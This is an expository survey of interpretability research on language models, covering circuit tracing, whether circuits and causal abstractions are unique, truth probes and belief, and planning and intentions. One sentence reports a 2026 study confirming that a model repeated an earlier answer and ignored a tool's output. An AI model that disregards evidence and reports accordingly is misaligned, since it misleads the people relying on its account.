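Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even there they found only a small part of what the model was doing. So the three cases show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are. A step missing from a graph may still be present in the model.

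Some of the method's failures have a known cause. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku chose "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software, written with odd spelling and capitals. The researchers could not trace why, because almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes.

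By late 2025 several groups had reproduced many of the original findings in open models with up to about 4 billion weights. In the joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen say that the mechanisms in these models are often less interesting than Haiku's, and that work on larger models is still under way. They also mention new versions of the method that trace attention.

There is little evidence about newer and larger models. Šekrst and Geld argue that circuit tracing does not scale, because each graph takes a lot of human work and a commercial model answers an enormous number of prompts. They also describe a 2026 Anthropic study of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, that used graphs to help confirm that a model had repeated an earlier answer and ignored a tool's output. De Varda and colleagues' method worked on models with up to 32 billion weights, but it identifies which units matter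 without explaining what they compute. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for circuit tracing on any of the leading models of 2026.

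## Do internal findings single out one mechanism?

We often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model reasoned or recalled, because different processes can give the same answers. Internal evidence may have the same problem, if different accounts of the inner process fit it. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the data and meets the standards of proof.

Take the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether A alone is 1 or B alone is 1. A small network could do both at once, with four inner units and this rule:

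output = (OR − AND) + (A only + B only)

| A | B | OR | AND | A only | B only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose any output above ½ counts as 1. If a researcher deletes the last two units, the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 0, which are still correct. Deleting the OR and AND units instead gives the same result. Each half therefore passes the test of reproducing the behaviour by itself, so a researcher who stopped after finding one half would have a perfect score but would have explained only half the network. Both halves fail a stricter test, which also requires that removing the circuit destroy the behaviour, while the whole network passes it.

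### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could search through the possible explanations instead of looking for a single good one. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible part of it as a separate network, and 85 of these parts, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates.

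One circuit can have several readings because activations are numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers count as "on". Imagine a network with two inner units:

h₁ = A + B

h₂ = A + B − ½ (or 0 if this is negative)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

The outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, as they should be. Since h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2, it works as an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as on, and as an AND gate if only 2 does. The same goes for h₂. So we can read h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, or the other way round, and both readings fit all four inputs.

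An intervention distinguishes them. We give the network the inputs 1 and 0 but set h₁ to 2, the value it has when both inputs are 1. If h₁ is the AND gate, the output should now count as 0. If it is the OR gate, the output should still count as 1. The actual output is 3 × 2 − 4 × ½ = 4, which counts as 1, so h₁ is the OR gate.

But interventions did not always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for each in the network. They copied a state from a run on one input into a run on another, made the same swap in the algorithm, and checked whether the network and the algorithm gave the same output. Researchers call the share of matches the interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms scored 100%, and 159 ways of placing them in the network achieved that score.

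As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Looking for the simplest explanation did not single out one either.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because adding one idle connection to a circuit makes a new circuit. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms can pass the same causal test. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so no new inputs could distinguish a general rule from a list of memorised answers. A language model can receive unlimited inputs, which gives researchers many more chances to tell its possible mechanisms apart. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn up to four functions at once.

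### Matching a network to an algorithm

The swap test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on the two agree. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

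Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, two diamonds and two smiling faces should get "yes" because both pairs match. A simple algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and compares the two results.

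Suppose a network is given two diamonds and two smiling faces, and researchers replace the state that supposedly stands for "the second pair match" with the state from a run in which the second pair differed. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be "no". If the network's answers match the algorithm's for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Lindsey and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind when they replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento".

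In a network that had learned the picture task, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to particular groups of units. After rotating the activations, they could match each step to a direction in activation space. Rotation is a simple, linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated mappings.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the translation. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must give different inputs different activations, and every possible output must be producible by some activation at that layer. The network must also be big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

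The reason is roughly that if no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated translation can then recover the input from the activation and calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have. After a swap, it can select an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The translation itself therefore carries out the algorithm's computation. A powerful probe that memorises random tags raises the same problem, but here it affects interventions too.

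The theorem covers only networks that already give the right answers, but Sutter and colleagues also tested models with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated learned translation, even the models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation.

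Geiger and colleagues point out that this strengthens an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object carries out almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. A language model that had only memorised its answers could then also count as reasoning in two steps. Some limit on the mapping is therefore needed even to rule out recall.

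### Different circuits in real language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but researchers can search for one repeatedly and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models and a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed sample. They searched three times for each model and sample, which gave 75 circuits. The search program removed connections between parts of the model when doing so barely changed the output.

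The overlap in the table is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the last column, the researchers added the connections found in only one condition to those shared by all five, then compared how much this improved accuracy in that condition and in the others. All figures are percentages.

| Model size (weights) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over |
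|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| 160 million | 58.9 | 55.7 | 92.6 |
| 410 million | 44.6 | 43.0 | 96.4 |
| 1 billion | 47.8 | 46.5 | 94.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5 | 36.6 | 97.0 |

Two searches using the same kind of words found circuits that differed almost as much as those from two searches using different kinds. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the full circuits' advantage over the connections shared by all five. When the researchers swapped activations between bands, the models with more than 70 million weights gave the answer that matched the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

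Their tests could have found two mechanisms if there had been two. They trained small models to follow a cue at the start of the prompt. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also worked equally well on each other's data, whereas the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

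For this reason, the very low overlap that de Varda and colleagues found between circuits for sums in digits and sums in words does not by itself show that a model uses two methods. They also found that models rarely solved a sum in words without using the digit circuit, which is better evidence that the mechanism matters.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 small, an older model, on the task of predicting who receives something. Searching for a circuit involves choices such as how to switch off parts of the model and how to score the result. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and tried 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common description placed the behaviour mainly in early layers (41.1% of circuits),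 and the next most common placed it in late layers (28.5%).

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable. On average, two of them agreed about 60% of the examples, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. To allow for chance, he used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The circuits scored 0.015. In the copying study, by contrast, pairs of circuits in the models with more than 70 million weights agreed on 78% to 93% of examples.

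The disagreement between the studies is probably smaller than it looks. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% for some circuit sizes to 95% for others. A circuit that fails half the time is a weak rival explanation for the model's success. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose settings to keep circuits accurate, and their circuits in the larger models retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Among Mahale's largest circuits, agreement rose to 92%. Kappa stayed below 0.05, so these circuits made their few mistakes on different examples. They are therefore not exact substitutes, but they may still reach the right answers by the same method.

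Mahale's study shows how much a published circuit can depend on the researcher's choices. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether they placed the behaviour mainly in early, middle or late layers. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the search finds something real, but a single search is weak evidence about where the mechanism is.

### How many neurons does a two-step answer need?

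Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activations they had when the model was asked only for the main character. This changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". The same procedure made the models answer with the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases, and changing 12 random neurons never did.

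He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This depended on how strongly the model had preferred the right answer, which Yavuz measured by the difference between its scores for the two answers. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases with a difference below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a difference of 4 or more. A difference of 4 means the right answer was about 55 times as probable as the other, since e⁴ ≈ 55. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is one for others to test.

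If a model gives "Scar" only a slightly higher probability than "Simba", a small change in any of several places will switch its answer to "Simba". Two separate groups of neurons that can each cause this switch may be parts of one state spread over many neurons rather than two mechanisms.

A group of neurons can also affect an answer without carrying the content of interest. In a smaller Qwen3 model, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons contributed to the right answer but showed no sign of carrying information about which capital it was. Comparing them with random neurons would not have revealed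 this.

### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can respond to the alignment theorem by allowing only simple translations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear translations fitted the name-order algorithm well only after a Pythia model had learned the task, and the fit improved roughly as the model did, as we would expect if the translation reflected something in the model. But the fit was sometimes better than the model's performance on the task, so even a linear translation may perform some of the computation itself.

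We also do not know that models store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks, an older design, can store a sequence of symbols in a form that no linear translation separates. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who consider only linear translations would miss one if it existed. Méloux and colleagues needed only a simple translation to read their circuits, a cut-off on each unit, and still did not get a unique explanation.

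A second safeguard is to test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated translation on names that weren't used in training, it failed. Geiger and colleagues think such tests matter because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do next. For example, a child who solves the picture task by the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also manage pairs of arrows. The California experiment does well by this standard, because nobody had trained a translation to make Claude say "Sacramento" and the answer followed from a hypothesis about what the Texas features did.

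We could also accept that more than one description is true. "This network computes XOR" and "this network combines an OR gate with an AND gate" do not conflict, because the second gives more detail. The helix and the rules of thumb in arithmetic may be another such pair. But Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level of detail, so differences in detail cannot reconcile all their results.

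Geiger and colleagues go further by distinguishing between carrying out an algorithm and being well explained by it. They describe a system that works out whether the first pair of pictures match, then computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. It never stores whether the second pair match, but we can calculate this from the two values it does store, the first pair's result and the final answer, because the second pair match exactly when those values are the same. Geiger and colleagues accept that the system carries out the three-step algorithm by their minimal definition, but allow that the algorithm may be a poor explanation of how the system succeeds.

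This definition is reasonable for some purposes, but it is too broad for deciding whether a model took an intermediate step, because almost anything we can calculate from the model's states would count as one. To decide that, researchers should look for a state that later parts of the model use, and that the researchers can change without first calculating the answer themselves.

### Which questions need a unique mechanism?

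Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence usually leaves a set of explanations that fit it equally well, but that a question still has a definite answer if every explanation in the set gives the same one. Using more kinds of test can make the set smaller. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and a test with a magnet can tell them apart.

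Whether a model recalled a whole answer is a question of this kind. Researchers might disagree about which neurons represent Texas, or how many there are, but the swap to California rules out pure recall under every plausible explanation. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues could tell whether the model was copying or using a memorised table, even though repeated searches never gave exactly the same circuit.

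Other questions need much more evidence. We can say that a model adds as a schoolchild does only if we exclude every other method that fits the evidence, including rules of thumb and rotating helices. Claiming that a model stores a piece of information in one particular state requires showing that no other state would do as well. Mahale's and Yavuz's results suggest that this will often be difficult.

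For the same reason, it is hard to show that a model skipped a step. In the Eiffel Tower example, if researchers disable every state they can find for France and the model still answers "Paris", it may have used a shortcut, or it may have another state for France that they missed. Earlier studies found that when researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate. To rule out the step, researchers would need to find the route the model used instead and show that it produces "Paris" without any information about the country.

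## What would make an internal state a belief, an intention or understanding?

Suppose researchers have found the state that leads Claude from Dallas to Austin, and have excluded the rival explanations. They can say that the state carries "Texas" and that later layers use it. Saying that Claude believes Dallas is in Texas goes further, and most people who try to establish this start by listing what a belief does in a person. They then pick an internal state that might be a belief and check whether it does the same things. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, call this the "Common-Sense Methodology", because the lists come from everyday psychology. Under this method, a state counts as a belief if it meets the list for belief but not the lists for desire and intention.

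### Why active concepts are not enough

Most features researchers have found stand for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers points out that we learn little from knowing which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding a feature for "not" would help only if we also knew what it applied to, since "Kill rats, not humans" and "Kill humans, not rats" contain the same concepts.

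Even when an internal state represents a complete proposition, whether it is a belief depends on the system's attitude to that proposition. An AI system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, aim to make it true, or merely suppose it.

Chalmers calls the attempt to find such attitudes propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is thought logging, or building a system that records all of a model's most relevant attitudes over time. A log for the Dallas question might read "judges that Dallas is in Texas; aims to name the capital of Texas". Circuit tracing gives us "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", with arrows between them, and a researcher adds verbs such as "judges" and "aims". Chalmers regards a full log as a long-term project but expects partial progress.

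### Four conditions on belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model internally tags statements as true or false and uses the tag in deciding what to write. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the tags are mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to know the truth.
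- Coherence: the tags fit together logically, and rephrasing a statement does not change its tag.
- Uniformity: the same tag, read in the same way, works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the tags help to determine what the model writes.

With people, there is a way to measure belief without looking inside. We ask someone for the probability x that it will rain, and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected payment is

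1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

This is highest when x = p, so it pays to be honest. A language model cannot collect the money, and might not care about it if it could. But researchers can read and change a model's internal states far more easily than a person's, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend examining those states.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model succeeds at so much. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and consider topics such as monetary policy later.

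Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe could be detecting any of these properties. Coherence does not rule out the alternatives either, because if most Westerners believe a statement, they mostly disbelieve its negation, so tags for popular opinion would also be fairly coherent.

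### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues had instead built a probe based on coherence, by looking for a state that has opposite values for a statement and its negation. That probe was also unreliable when the wording of the negations changed.

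Later probes did better. According to Friedman and Duede's summary, Marks and Tegmark found a direction in larger models that separates true from false statements across datasets, and could make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, by intervening. Bürger and colleagues then proposed that there are two directions, which explains why the early probes failed. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

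t × G + t × n × P

G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction whose meaning flips when the sentence contains "not". The product t × n is +1 whenever the claim would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in Australia" is true, so t is +1, and it contains "not", so n is −1. The product is −1 because "Paris is in Australia" is false.

A probe trained only on ordinary sentences cannot separate the two directions and learns their sum, G + P. If the directions are at right angles and have lengths g and p, its scores are

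ordinary sentence: t(g² + p²)

negated sentence: t(g² − p²)

When p is larger than g, the probe gets ordinary sentences right and negated ones backwards.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this pattern when they probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, where guessing would give 0.5, which means they almost always ranked false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. At layer 7 the flipping direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers the general direction was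 the stronger of the two, and the probes worked on negated sentences too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions are a stage in the model's processing.

A natural reading is that the early layers register whether Paris is associated with France, as word vectors might, and later layers take account of the "not". If so, a probe's failure in an early layer is little evidence about whether the model tracks truth in later ones.

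*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes a reason why training that rewards only good predictions would produce such a state. It gives a mathematical account, based on a very simple model, in which detecting that one statement is true lets a model predict the true continuation of the next one more confidently. In this account, the direction emerges even when all the training text is true.

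The uniformity requirement is harder to meet. Poulis and colleagues compared simple facts with counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities) and with sums such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. Probes could detect whether simple facts were true in the early to middle layers, but could do this for the sums and longer counts only in much later layers. Probes also transferred far less well to statements that took several steps to check. Telling the model to judge correctness changed the direction the probes found, and sometimes made them transfer better between factual tasks.

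These results are evidence against a single truth tag that works everywhere, but weaker evidence against belief, because the researchers labelled each sum by whether it was correct, not by whether the model took it to be correct. If the model had not finished the calculation by the end of the sentence, it had no belief about the sum for the probe to find.

### Truth that the answer ignores

A state could meet the other three conditions and still have no effect on what the model writes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probe results with the models' own answers in six models, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every model, probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly. Before post-training, several models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, but post-training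 corrected their answers. So before post-training these models had an accurate state that they did not use to answer the questions, though they may have used it for other purposes, such as continuing a text.

Post-training does not always help. When Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes again separated the two kinds well, but the answers often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers slightly less sensitive to the difference. It is unclear how often models have information that their answers leave out. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its full title.

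### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. A state must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have arisen through selection. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act.

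*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief, which show why dispositions matter. To desire something is to be inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be inclined to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella is in the car will go to the car. Since each definition depends on the other attitude, no single action reveals either, and we need to look for a pattern across many situations. A truth tag that affects only a model's answers to "true or false?" shows very little of this pattern.

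Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals. They find the way models play games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence.

The case is stronger for what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning procedure to a language model. In a simulated town called Smallville, researchers gave one such agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify its beliefs with sentences in its memory file, which anyone can read without a probe. But the surrounding program gives those sentences their role, so the example supports attributing beliefs to the whole agent, not to the network's activations.

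### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede mainly object that the truth probes cannot tell belief from acceptance. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Accepted claims affect what people do, can concern any subject, and have to fit together reasonably well. On a test of settled facts, most accepted claims would also be true. A state could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief.

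Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each change. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance depends on the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede conclude that a test would have to vary the context, the evidence and the stakes. For example, if a model plans routes using an inspection report on a bridge, researchers could first change only the cargo, from gravel to schoolchildren, and then change only the report.

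The results would need care, because stakes affect what a believer does as well. Suppose the model gives probability p to the bridge holding, gains B by crossing and loses L if it collapses. It should cross when

pB > (1 − p)L

With p = 0.99, it should cross if L is less than 99 times B, and take the detour otherwise. Its choice may therefore change with the cargo while its belief stays the same. Choices that no single p explains would be the sign of acceptance. For example, given the same report, it might treat the bridge as certain to hold in a rough plan but as having no better than an even chance of holding in a final one.

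Researchers could also record the truth direction during such a test and see whether it changes with the report or with the cargo. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can make distinctions this fine, and say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. Their doubt seems right for existing probes, which researchers have trained on lists of plain facts, but it is no reason to think the activations lack the difference. A deeper problem is that some philosophers think human beliefs are fragmented too, with different contexts bringing out different beliefs. If they are right, variation between contexts does not always indicate acceptance.

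### Does a planned rhyme amount to an intention?

The philosopher Iwan Williams has applied the same method to intention, as he explains in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* He uses five properties, drawing heavily on Bratman's work. Intentions have a directive function, meaning that they are supposed to change the world, not describe it. If the fridge is empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, but someone who intends to put beer in it should go and get some. Intentions can concern the distant future, so a young person can intend to retire at 65. They can be abstract, like the intention to get a well-paid job of some kind. They involve commitment, because they settle which of several competing desires a person will act on, and people don't reconsider them without a reason. They also support planning by prompting people to find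 ways to carry them out and to rule out incompatible projects.

Williams considers two kinds of internal state that might have these properties. One is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues found by giving models patterns such as "rich, poor, young, old, up", which a model continues with "down". The researchers identified the attention heads that contributed most to such answers, averaged each head's output over many examples, and added the averages. When they inserted this vector while a model read only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The vector seems to direct the model to give an opposite, and it is abstract because it does not specify which word.

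The other candidate is the kind of feature that promotes a particular output, such as the "rabbit" features with which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme about the carrot. These features do fairly well on planning, because they influence the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Planned rhymes are not unique to Haiku, since *What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. Both kinds of state can affect output at least ten tokens ahead, though this is a much shorter span than a person covers in planning for retirement.

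Williams thinks the candidates do worst on commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and all seem to influence what follows. A person may want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but would not normally intend both. In Williams's view, the features bias the model towards several endings without committing it to one, and it might end the couplet on "rabbit" in only seven of ten attempts.

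Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep fallback plans in mind and let them affect how they carry out the main plan. Someone who thinks a restaurant may be full might choose one with others nearby. The influence of "habit" on the line is therefore compatible with a commitment to "rabbit".

The reply shows that parallel activity does not rule out commitment, but it does not show that Haiku is committed. A person turns to the fallback when something goes wrong, whereas Haiku might end on "habit" when nothing has. But part of the variation in endings comes from outside the network, because the surrounding program picks each token at random according to its probability. If the program always picked the most likely token, Haiku would write the same couplet every time, with the same features active. So the variety of endings is poor evidence either way. A more informative test would be to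 introduce an obstacle to ending on "rabbit" halfway through the line and see whether the model works around it or switches to another rhyme.

There is a little evidence about stability, the other part of commitment. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models generated random samples and researchers predicted later tokens from the activations. The models' plans shifted at first, but as the text grew longer, the R² of the predictions rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1 for a Qwen model. This looks like growing commitment to a plan, although the predictions may also have improved because a longer text leaves fewer natural ways to continue.

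In his abstract on PhilPeople, Williams calls the result mixed. He suspects the question may have no clean yes or no answer, because a state can have some of the properties of an intention without the rest. Chalmers allows for such cases with his generalized propositional attitudes, which include states that fall outside the everyday categories. We could then say that a language model has goals or a world model, and work out what those states do, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

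### Three tiers of understanding

Understanding needs a different kind of list because it is not an attitude to a single proposition. Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea many philosophers share, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects and the internal structure this requires.

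| Tier | What the model connects | Internal structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge in words and pictures |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, updated as things change | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit in place of memorised cases | Adding numbers as angles on a clock |

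At the conceptual tier, a feature must respond to a thing in its many forms, and more strongly to that thing than to anything else. Otherwise the Golden Gate Bridge feature might represent famous landmarks in general. Beckmann and Queloz add that the feature must play a causal role in the model, because any system that predicts well will contain states that happen to correlate with things in the world. They cite the experiment in which researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and Claude then described itself as the bridge.

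Like other strong steering, this is weak evidence of what the feature normally does. Tarng and colleagues found better evidence that features unify different appearances. Their feature for eyes is active for inputs that have almost nothing in common except what they depict: descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in ":)" and lines of code that draw eyes.

At the next tier, the links can be less flexible than a person's knowledge. The edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in GPT-J worked in one direction only, so the model had a link from the tower to the city but not a general grasp of where the tower was. The clearest examples of principled understanding come from small networks trained on a single task. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining several rules that each cover many sums, which puts its method somewhere between memorised facts and a single principle. Beckmann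 and Queloz expect such mixtures, and their tiers classify the mechanism behind a particular task, not the model as a whole.

Beckmann and Queloz also hold that the findings undermine the picture of models as mere imitators "only once those findings are integrated within a theoretical account of understanding". An experiment can show that a network has replaced a hundred memorised sums with one circuit. To conclude that the network now understands addition better, we also need the premise that understanding consists in connecting many facts under a principle. Someone who thinks understanding a method requires being able to explain it would judge Haiku by its account of carrying the 1, which was false. On Beckmann and Queloz's theory, it matters more that Haiku uses the same feature for a sum and for the date of a journal.

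## Do the tests assume a theory of what thinking requires?

The conditions for belief, intention and understanding all come from theories about people. Someone who doubts those theories can object to the whole attempt to find thought inside a model:

1. A mechanism counts as thinking only given a bridge principle, which says that mechanisms of that kind are thinking.
2. Bridge principles come from theories of human thought.
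3. Philosophers and scientists disagree about those theories.
4. So evidence about a model's mechanisms inherits their disagreement.

This is true, but the disagreement matters only where rival theories imply different answers. Hardly any theory of reasoning counts reciting a memorised sentence as reasoning. If researchers find that a model recited an answer, they can conclude, without first choosing a theory, that it did not reason on that occasion. But whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned when it added 36 and 59 by parallel rules of thumb depends on the theory.

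A theory can also affect a study before anyone draws a conclusion. Researchers use it to choose what to look for, and may miss what it leaves out, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT missed the distinction between "mine" and "yours". They use it to name what they find, and the name may imply more than the experiment showed. They may also assume that whatever accompanies thought in people is necessary for thought anywhere.

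All of these problems arise in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude by Gurnee and colleagues that Anthropic published in July 2026. Anthropic also published comments it had invited from neuroscientists, philosophers and an interpretability researcher, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The commentators mostly accept the data but draw different conclusions from them.

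### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. For example, someone cooking dinner while talking to a friend keeps their balance, parses the friend's sentences and stirs the pot without attending to any of it. When they smell burning, they can mention the smell, work out where it comes from and decide to turn down the heat.

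This is a theory of consciousness, but it most directly explains access to information. In 1995, Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the one who has it. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether Claude has some states that it can report and reason with, alongside many others that it cannot. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, but their question bears on thought either way.

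They looked for five properties, which Anthropic lists in its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026):

- Report: the model can say what the state contains.
- Control: the model can bring a concept into this state when told to think about it.
- Reasoning: the state carries the unspoken steps of a problem.
- Flexible use: many different tasks can draw on the same state.
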